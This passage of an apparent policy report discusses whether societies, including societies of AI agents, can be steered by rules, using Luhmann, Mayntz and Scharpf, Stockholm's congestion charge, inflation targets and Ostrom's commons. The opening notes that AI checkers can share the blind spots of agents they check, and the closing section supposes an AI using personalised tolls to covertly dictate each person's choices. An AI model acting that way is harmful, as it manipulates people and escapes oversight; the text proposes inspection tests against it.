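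This objection is right about conflicts of interest, but copies can still have trouble coordinating. In experiments by Flint Ashery and colleagues, every group consisted of copies of one model with the same incentives. The copies still behaved differently once they had different memories, and together they developed a bias that the owner would not have found in any single copy. Copies that work for different customers would also receive conflicting instructions. A landlord's agent and a tenant's agent may be the same model, but one has to ask for a higher rent and the other for a lower one.

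The objection also assumes the owner knows the system has the right goals. If the owner is wrong, identical copies are the worst case, because all of them have the same fault. Ghoroghi makes the related point about well-behaved agents that no political community has ever relied on good character alone. However, institutions staffed by more copies of the same model would provide little protection, because the copies, like other AI checkers, can share the blind spots of the agents they check.

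How much these arguments matter depends on whether real societies of agents appear, and by Lee and colleagues' standard there are none yet. Large simulations usually give agents goals that their designer chose for the group. Experiments on collusion give agents conflicting goals, but often have only two sellers. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted by mid-2026 rarely connected their agents to one another on purpose, and their customer-facing systems often had only one agent active at a time. These companies can still rule their agents fairly easily, partly because this caution has kept the agents from forming a society.

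## Can setting rules steer a society to a chosen goal?

Nobody can command AI agents that belong to many different owners, and no government decides everything its citizens do, so in both cases a central authority must rely mostly on rules and incentives. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who denied that politics could be society's steering centre, thought that rules and incentives would not be enough to steer a society either.

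Luhmann described modern society as a set of systems, such as politics, law, the economy and science, each of which interprets the world through one question. In the summary by Mayntz and Scharpf (2005), in *Politische Steuerung*, the question in law is whether something is legal, in the economy whether somebody pays, and in politics who holds power. A demand from one system reaches another only as an "irritation", a disturbance that the second system interprets in its own terms. A government can pass laws and spend money, but it cannot decide how the economy will interpret those actions.

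*Irritation Design* (Mölders, 2021) quotes Luhmann as saying that when a society notices an ecological problem, politics responds with rhetoric, the economy with higher prices and science with research projects, and no central authority deals with the problem for everyone. Luhmann accepted that a government can change what firms find attractive. If it makes a dirty fuel expensive, a company may switch to a cleaner one and advertise itself as green, or it may go bankrupt. In this report's terms, he thought politics could influence the economy but not steer it, and he once compared economic policy to a rain dance.

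Renate Mayntz and Fritz Scharpf answer that steering is possible because they had seen it happen: some of the government programmes they had studied over decades worked. Mayntz had also found that German health care resisted reform mainly because organised groups fought it. This obstacle differs from the one Luhmann described, since a government can bargain with a doctors' association or outvote it. Other research found that firms responded much more strongly to financial incentives when a persuasion campaign accompanied them, which is hard to explain if messages from outside are only noise.

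### The test of economic policy

In the 1970s, many countries had mass unemployment and accelerating inflation, while others kept nearly everyone in work and prices fairly stable. In Luhmann's theory, such differences are due to chance. Mayntz and Scharpf looked for the conditions that produced them.

Mayntz and Scharpf's list of successful countries changes with each decade. Austria, Sweden and Germany did well in the 1970s, Japan and Germany in the 1980s, and the United States, Britain, Denmark and the Netherlands in the 1990s. Luck could produce such a list, and they warn against concluding from it that any country can steer its economy. In *Politische Steuerung* (2004), an earlier spoken version of the lecture, Scharpf rejected both the thermostat and the economic plan as comparisons for political steering. He preferred a sailing regatta, in which crews with unreliable compasses try to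 hold a rough course in changing winds. The crews can't guarantee when they will arrive, but they have some control over their course, unlike people on a drifting raft.

Mayntz and Scharpf concede that states have since lost much of their control over their economies, as Luhmann might have predicted. They blame political decisions, above all the removal of controls on moving capital abroad. If government bonds pay 2% after tax and investors have to keep their money at home, a factory expected to return 3% will attract them. Once investors can earn 5% abroad, nobody will build the factory unless it is expected to return 5%, so a government that wants the jobs has to cut taxes or offer something else. Lower trade barriers had a similar effect, because firms could move production abroad and still sell to their old customers.

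Mayntz and Scharpf argue that economic forces did not make this inevitable. Trade and foreign investment peaked just before the First World War, collapsed in the 1930s when states closed their borders to goods and money, and did not pass the old peak until the end of the 1980s. If economic systems simply outgrew politics, trade and investment should have kept rising.

This answers Luhmann well on the cause, but it does less to show that governments can steer an economy. Mayntz and Scharpf allow that governments may have misjudged what opening their economies would lead to. A government that gives away its control by accident has affected the economy, but has not brought it to a chosen goal. Whole economies are also a poor test, because so many things change at once. A policy that a government switches on, off and on again gives clearer evidence.

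### Stockholm's congestion charge

In January 2006 Stockholm began a seven-month trial of a charge on driving into or out of the inner city. Before the trial, journeys on the main roads typically took about three times as long as when the roads were empty. The charge was €1 to €2 per crossing on weekdays, depending on the time, with a maximum of €6 a day. Planners set it to reduce traffic across the boundary by 10 to 15%, but left drivers to decide how to respond (Eliasson 2014, *The Stockholm congestion charges*).

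Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues (2012), in *The Stockholm congestion charges*, compared weekday traffic across the boundary with the same months of 2005:

| Period | Charge | Traffic compared with 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2006 | On | 28% lower |
| March to June 2006 | On | 21% lower |
| August 2006 to July 2007 | Off | 5 to 10% lower |
| August to December 2007 | On | 19% lower |
| 2009 | On | 18% lower |
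| First half of 2011 | On | 20% lower |

The charge very likely caused the fall in traffic, since few other causes would have started and stopped on the same dates. Traffic did not fully return to its old level when the charge stopped. Some drivers may have found that they preferred the bus, or had already bought a motorcycle. Roadworks and faulty counters make the size of this lasting effect uncertain.

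The figures for later years understate the effect. Employment in the county rose by 11.6% between 2005 and 2011, which alone would have increased traffic by nearly 10%. Higher fuel prices and fewer cars per worker would have reduced it by about 7%. Without the charge, traffic would therefore have been about 3% higher than in 2005. It was 20% lower, so the charge had reduced it by about 22%, slightly more than in the trial. The effect lasted for at least those five years, despite fears that people would get used to paying, and even though inflation and new tax deductions had made the charge cheaper in real terms for many drivers.

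The charge eliminated about 24% of car commutes across the boundary, and nearly all of those commuters switched to public transport. Shoppers and other private drivers went elsewhere or made fewer trips, and delivery firms combined journeys or changed routes. Nobody at city hall chose which journeys should disappear. The charge worked roughly as Luhmann said a government can affect the economy, by changing what was attractive to people with their own goals. But the effect lasted, which his pessimism gives little reason to expect.

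Whether this counts as steering depends on how precisely we define the goal. The prediction of 10 to 15% was far from the actual result, but if the aim was a reduction of at least that much, the city achieved and maintained it. An exemption for cars that could run on alternative fuels was less precise. It helped raise their share of traffic from 3% in 2006 to 15% in 2009, but it didn't control which fuel people used, since it also covered owners who filled an ethanol car with petrol.

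The charge also changed what people wanted. Just before the trial, only 34% of residents expected to vote for it, according to TransportXtra's *Introducing road user charging need not be political suicide*, but 53% of voters in the city supported it in the referendum after the trial. Eliasson, Hultkrantz and colleagues, in *The Stockholm congestion charging trial 2006*, attribute much of the change to journeys becoming noticeably faster. Voters would probably have rejected the charge if the referendum had come before the trial.

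### Steering by announcement

Central banks with an inflation target try to control inflation partly by shaping what people expect. New Zealand adopted the first such target in 1990, and Britain followed in 1992. The government or the bank announces a figure, now usually 2% a year, and the bank moves its interest rate to reach it. A higher rate makes borrowing more expensive, so people spend less and firms find it harder to raise prices. Firms and workers still negotiate their own prices and wages.

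The announcement helps because firms set many prices months in advance. A bakery that expects its suppliers, staff and rivals to ask for 2% more will raise its own prices by about 2%. If most firms do the same, inflation is about 2% and their expectation proves correct. A forecast that people believe tends to come true here because the bakery wants to stay in line with everyone else. The radio forecast of a quick trip over the bridge failed because drivers want to avoid other drivers.

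Belief in the inflation target also reduces the unemployment needed to bring inflation back down after a shock. In the example used earlier to explain Lucas's criticism of forecasting, unemployment is 5% when inflation matches expectations and changes by half a point for each point of difference between them. Suppose higher energy prices raise inflation from 2% to 6% for one year. If people still expect 2% the next year, inflation can return to 2% with unemployment at 5%. If they have come to expect 6%, the central bank can reach 2% only by bringing inflation four points below what they expect, which raises unemployment to 7% for a year.

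For a long time the results looked excellent. The governor of the Bank of England has to write a public letter if inflation misses the target by more than a percentage point, and no governor had to write one between 1997 and April 2007. But inflation was also falling in countries without targets. The economists Laurence Ball and Niamh Sheridan compared seven rich countries that had adopted targets by the mid-1990s with thirteen that had not. Inflation fell further in the first group, but it had started higher, and once they allowed for that, they found no clear benefit from having a target.

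Between 2021 and 2023 central banks missed their inflation targets badly. The pandemic had disrupted supplies, governments had spent heavily, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up energy prices. The banks at first expected the rise in inflation to pass by itself. Inflation peaked at 9.1% in the United States in June 2022, and at 10.6% in the euro area and 11.1% in Britain that October. The Bank of England raised its interest rate from 0.1% in December 2021 to 5.25% in August 2023, and inflation was back at 2% in May 2024.

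Unemployment rose only slightly, as one would expect if people had kept believing in the target. But energy prices also fell, which would have reduced inflation whatever people believed. British prices also stayed above the level the target implied. In May 2024 they were about 21% higher than three years earlier, whereas inflation of 2% a year would have raised them by 6%. By the summer of 2025 inflation had climbed again, to 3.8%. Over several decades the Bank has held inflation near a chosen figure, but in the worst two years it could only influence it, so its record is more like Scharpf's yacht than a thermostat.

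### One target or many

Stockholm and the Bank of England each had a single numerical target, but the philosopher Gerald Gaus thinks that governing for several goals at once is usually hopeless. Gaus (2019) argues in *What Might Democratic Self-Governance in a Complex Social World Look Like?* that the effect of each rule depends on the others. A strict ban on squatting, for example, will have a different effect in a city with good care for homeless people than in one without it. If a city can adopt or reject each of ten rules, there are 1,024 possible combinations. In the worst case, knowing how well one combination works doesn't help predict how well another will work, even if they differ by a single rule, so reformers can only try combinations at random.

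Gaus concedes that a reformer who cares about only one result may be able to achieve it. He sees a problem when correcting the first policy's side effects requires a second policy, which has side effects of its own. How often this happens is an empirical question, and Stockholm's congestion charge is evidence that it does not always happen. Researchers checked whether the charge had hurt shops or changed where households and firms located, and mostly found small effects. But a congestion charge may be unusually self-contained compared with a reform of schools or housing.

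### Rules made by the people who live under them

Gaus draws on the fieldwork of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities share fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation water. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described communities that had kept such resources going, in some cases for centuries, without state control or division into private property. Many economists had assumed that users would ruin the resources without one or the other.

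One of Ostrom's more recent cases was a fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about a hundred fishers had been fighting over the best places. After more than ten years of trial and error, they arrived at a simple rule. Each September they list the fishing places and draw lots for them. Every boat then moves one place east each day until January, and one place west each day from January until May, so everybody gets a turn at the best places as the fish migrate. A fisher notices at once if another boat is in his place, so the system needs hardly any outside policing. Ostrom doubted that officials in the capital could have devised such a rule without spending a long time fishing there.

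She found eight features that the lasting arrangements tended to share:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more contribute more.
3. Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors watch the resource and its users, and answer to the users or are users themselves.
5. Penalties start small and increase with repeated or serious offences.
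6. People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government accepts the users' right to organise.
8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, local groups belong to larger ones that handle the wider problems.

The planner in the common pool experiment developed something like the fifth feature on its own, since it soon readmitted the players it had cut off.

Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies that tested Ostrom's principles and reported in 2010 that the evidence supported them well. They split three of the principles in two, for example by separating the boundary around the users from the boundary around the resource. The review makes it unlikely that Ostrom had picked only cases that fit. It is weaker evidence that adopting the principles would rescue a failing fishery, because a community that already trusts its members may find it easier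 both to write good rules and to look after its fish. Most of the studies dealt with fairly small groups.

At Alanya the state did little more than give fishing cooperatives the right to make local arrangements. The fishers made the rule themselves, and so steered their use of the fishery without a central authority directing them. Ostrom called arrangements with several partly independent centres of decision *polycentric*. If rules interact as unpredictably as Gaus believes, a polycentric system has the advantage that many places can try different combinations at once, and a bad one need not harm places that didn't try it. The weakness is that one centre can leave another to bear the harm it causes, as when an upstream town pollutes a downstream town's water. Self-government also fails quite often. Two other Turkish fisheries that Ostrom described, at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir, suffered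 from overcrowding and unresolved conflicts.

### Why self-government needs a state nearby

Ostrom's work on groundwater near Los Angeles shows how a state can help people limit their use of a shared resource. By the 1930s, cities and companies around Pasadena were pumping groundwater faster than rain replaced it, and nobody wanted to cut back alone. In 1937 Pasadena sued the others, and the court asked a state agency to find out how much water there was. Nearly all the parties agreed to reduce their pumping in proportion once they had the agency's figures, partly because they couldn't predict how the judge would rule. The judge made the agreement binding, and the agency supervised it. The parties worked out the solution themselves, but without the court they might have kept pumping too much.

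Mayntz describes self-governing groups as negotiating in the "shadow of hierarchy", the possibility that the state will impose a law if they don't act. Suppose an industry could reduce its pollution through a voluntary scheme costing £4 million a year, while a law would cost it £10 million a year because officials don't know the cheapest methods. If the industry expects no law, it does nothing. If it sees a 50% chance that inaction will lead to the law, doing nothing costs an average of £5 million a year, so the scheme is cheaper. The scheme remains cheaper as long as that chance is above 40%.

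The government in this example doesn't need to know the £4 million method, or even that one exists. It needs only the power to impose something worse and a reputation for being willing to use it. Similarly, people believe a central bank's announced target partly because the bank can cause a recession if they don't. The threat also has to be hard to escape. A company that can move its factory abroad has less to fear from the law, so the opening of economies that Mayntz and Scharpf describe weakened the state even in negotiations where it gave no orders.

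A state that steps in too readily can also do damage. In 1957 Nepal nationalised forests that villages had managed under their own customs. Villagers lost their reason to protect the trees, and the government had too few guards to take over. Many forests deteriorated, although historians dispute how much. Nepal later began handing forests back to local user groups.

### Governing the mixture

Most governments therefore combine orders with markets and self-government, and somebody has to decide on the proportions. The British political theorist Bob Jessop calls this work "collibration", the rebalancing of different ways of coordinating people. He lists four in *Social Imaginaries, Structuration, Learning, and Collibration*: markets, commands, networks of people who negotiate, and solidarity. In his account the state governs directly and also decides when to let firms compete, when to have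 them negotiate and when to legislate.

Jessop argues that every one of these methods eventually fails, because each relies on a simplified picture of a world too complicated to grasp whole. His example for markets is Alan Greenspan, the former head of the American central bank, who told Congress in October 2008 that he had found a flaw in his model of how the world works. Negotiated networks can fail because talks take time, the participants define the problem wrongly, or circumstances change before they agree. Jessop therefore wants governments to keep several methods ready and switch when one fails. Like Ashby, he thinks a regulator needs a variety of responses, even if the spare ones look wasteful in quiet times.

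He admits that choosing the mixture can fail too, and recommends acting as if success were possible while expecting to fall short. The advice is sensible, but the claim behind it is hard to test. If any incomplete result counts as failure, Stockholm's charge failed because some queues remained. It is more useful to ask how soon a government notices that a method is working badly and whether it can change course. Stockholm did unusually well on this because it measured traffic from the first day and had arranged a vote on whether to continue.

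Jessop also suspects that self-government is sometimes a way to control people that takes fewer resources. A government that invites its critics into a partnership may turn them into what he calls "agents of their own subordination".

### Rule in disguise

People can carry out somebody else's plan without being told to or noticing the plan. Cristianini and Scantamburlo (2019), in *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation*, describe two ways to build a "social machine", a system in which people do some of the work. One is to tell people what to do, as the designer of an assembly line does. The other is to let people pursue their own goals under rules that turn their actions into the result the designer wanted.

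The ESP game, which went online in 2003, is a clear example of the second kind. Two strangers saw the same picture and scored if they typed the same word. They played for fun, but the words they agreed on made good labels for the picture. The game's inventors calculated that 5,000 players could label more than 400 million pictures in a month. The players were free to stop and mostly enjoyed themselves, but they were doing a job somebody else had defined.

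Defaults can be just as effective. From 2012, British employers had to enrol most workers in a pension unless the workers opted out. Among eligible employees in private firms, the share saving in a workplace pension rose from 42% in 2012 to 86% in 2019. Employers also had to contribute, so the default doesn't explain the whole increase. Whoever sets the default in such a scheme decides what most people will do, even though anyone can opt out.

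A formula can direct institutions in the same way. Cristianini and Scantamburlo cite research on universities, which responded to published rankings by changing how they selected students and spent money, and by hiring managers to look after their rank. The rankings' publishers influenced universities through their choice of what to count, without giving orders. Cristianini and Scantamburlo expect power to shift generally to whoever sets the rewards. They were responding to a 2013 proposal by the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly that governments regulate by continuous measurement and feedback, as ride-hailing apps do when they remove drivers with poor ratings.

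The objection goes too far if it treats every incentive as a hidden command. Stockholm's planners also wanted a particular result and used people's own purposes to get it, but they announced the goal and published the charges, and citizens could vote the scheme out. The pension savers also knew more than the players did, since the government told them about the default, while a player could label pictures for weeks without learning what the labels were for.

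### When everyone has a personal price

An AI that tailored incentives to each person would bring governing much closer to ruling. In the bridge example, the city can use a single toll to bring the traffic to 500 cars, but it can't choose which drivers cross. Suppose an AI knows exactly how much each driver would pay to save half an hour. If the bridge is worth £6 to Anna, she will cross it at a toll of £5.99 and take the ring road at £6.01. By setting 1,000 personal tolls, the AI can choose which 500 drivers cross, just as if it had given each driver an order.

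Personal tolls give the authority the control over detail that Hayek thought a governor must give up, because it has as many instruments as there are people. They also take almost everything the drivers gain, since Anna pays £5.99 for something worth £6 to her. She would soon have a reason to hide how much she values her time, so real personal tolls would be less exact than these. But an AI that guessed right nine times in ten would still decide where most people drove.

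Asking people whether they feel free won't separate the two cases. Asking whether they can refuse won't either, because Anna can always refuse by paying the extra two pence. Varying the price from person to person doesn't by itself make it a command. Finland bases some speeding fines on income, and few people would say this means it rules its drivers.

A better test is how the authority responds when someone makes a choice it didn't want. A driver in Stockholm who paid the charge and drove anyway faced the same charge the next day. The city could respond to the total number of cars, but it had no target for her individually. If an AI raises her toll after each crossing until she gives up, it has decided what she in particular must do, and the toll is effectively a command. Ostrom's increasing penalties also depend on a person's past, but they pass this test because they punish people for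 breaking a rule, not for making a permitted choice, and the same scale applies to everyone.

A very good AI could set the right toll the first time, so that nobody ever refused and the records showed no adjustments. An inspector would then have to test the system with invented drivers who are alike in everything the published rules mention, such as the time of day and the type of car, but differ in how stubborn they seem. If the system charges them different tolls, it is targeting individual drivers. A law that only requires disclosure doesn't go this far. Since November 2025, New York State has made many sellers tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price, but the notice need not explain what the price was meant to make them do.

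Software is easier to inspect in this way than human officials, because an inspector can test a copy of the system on thousands of invented drivers in an afternoon. The authority would have to hand over the version it uses on real drivers, and someone independent of the authority would need the power to require this.
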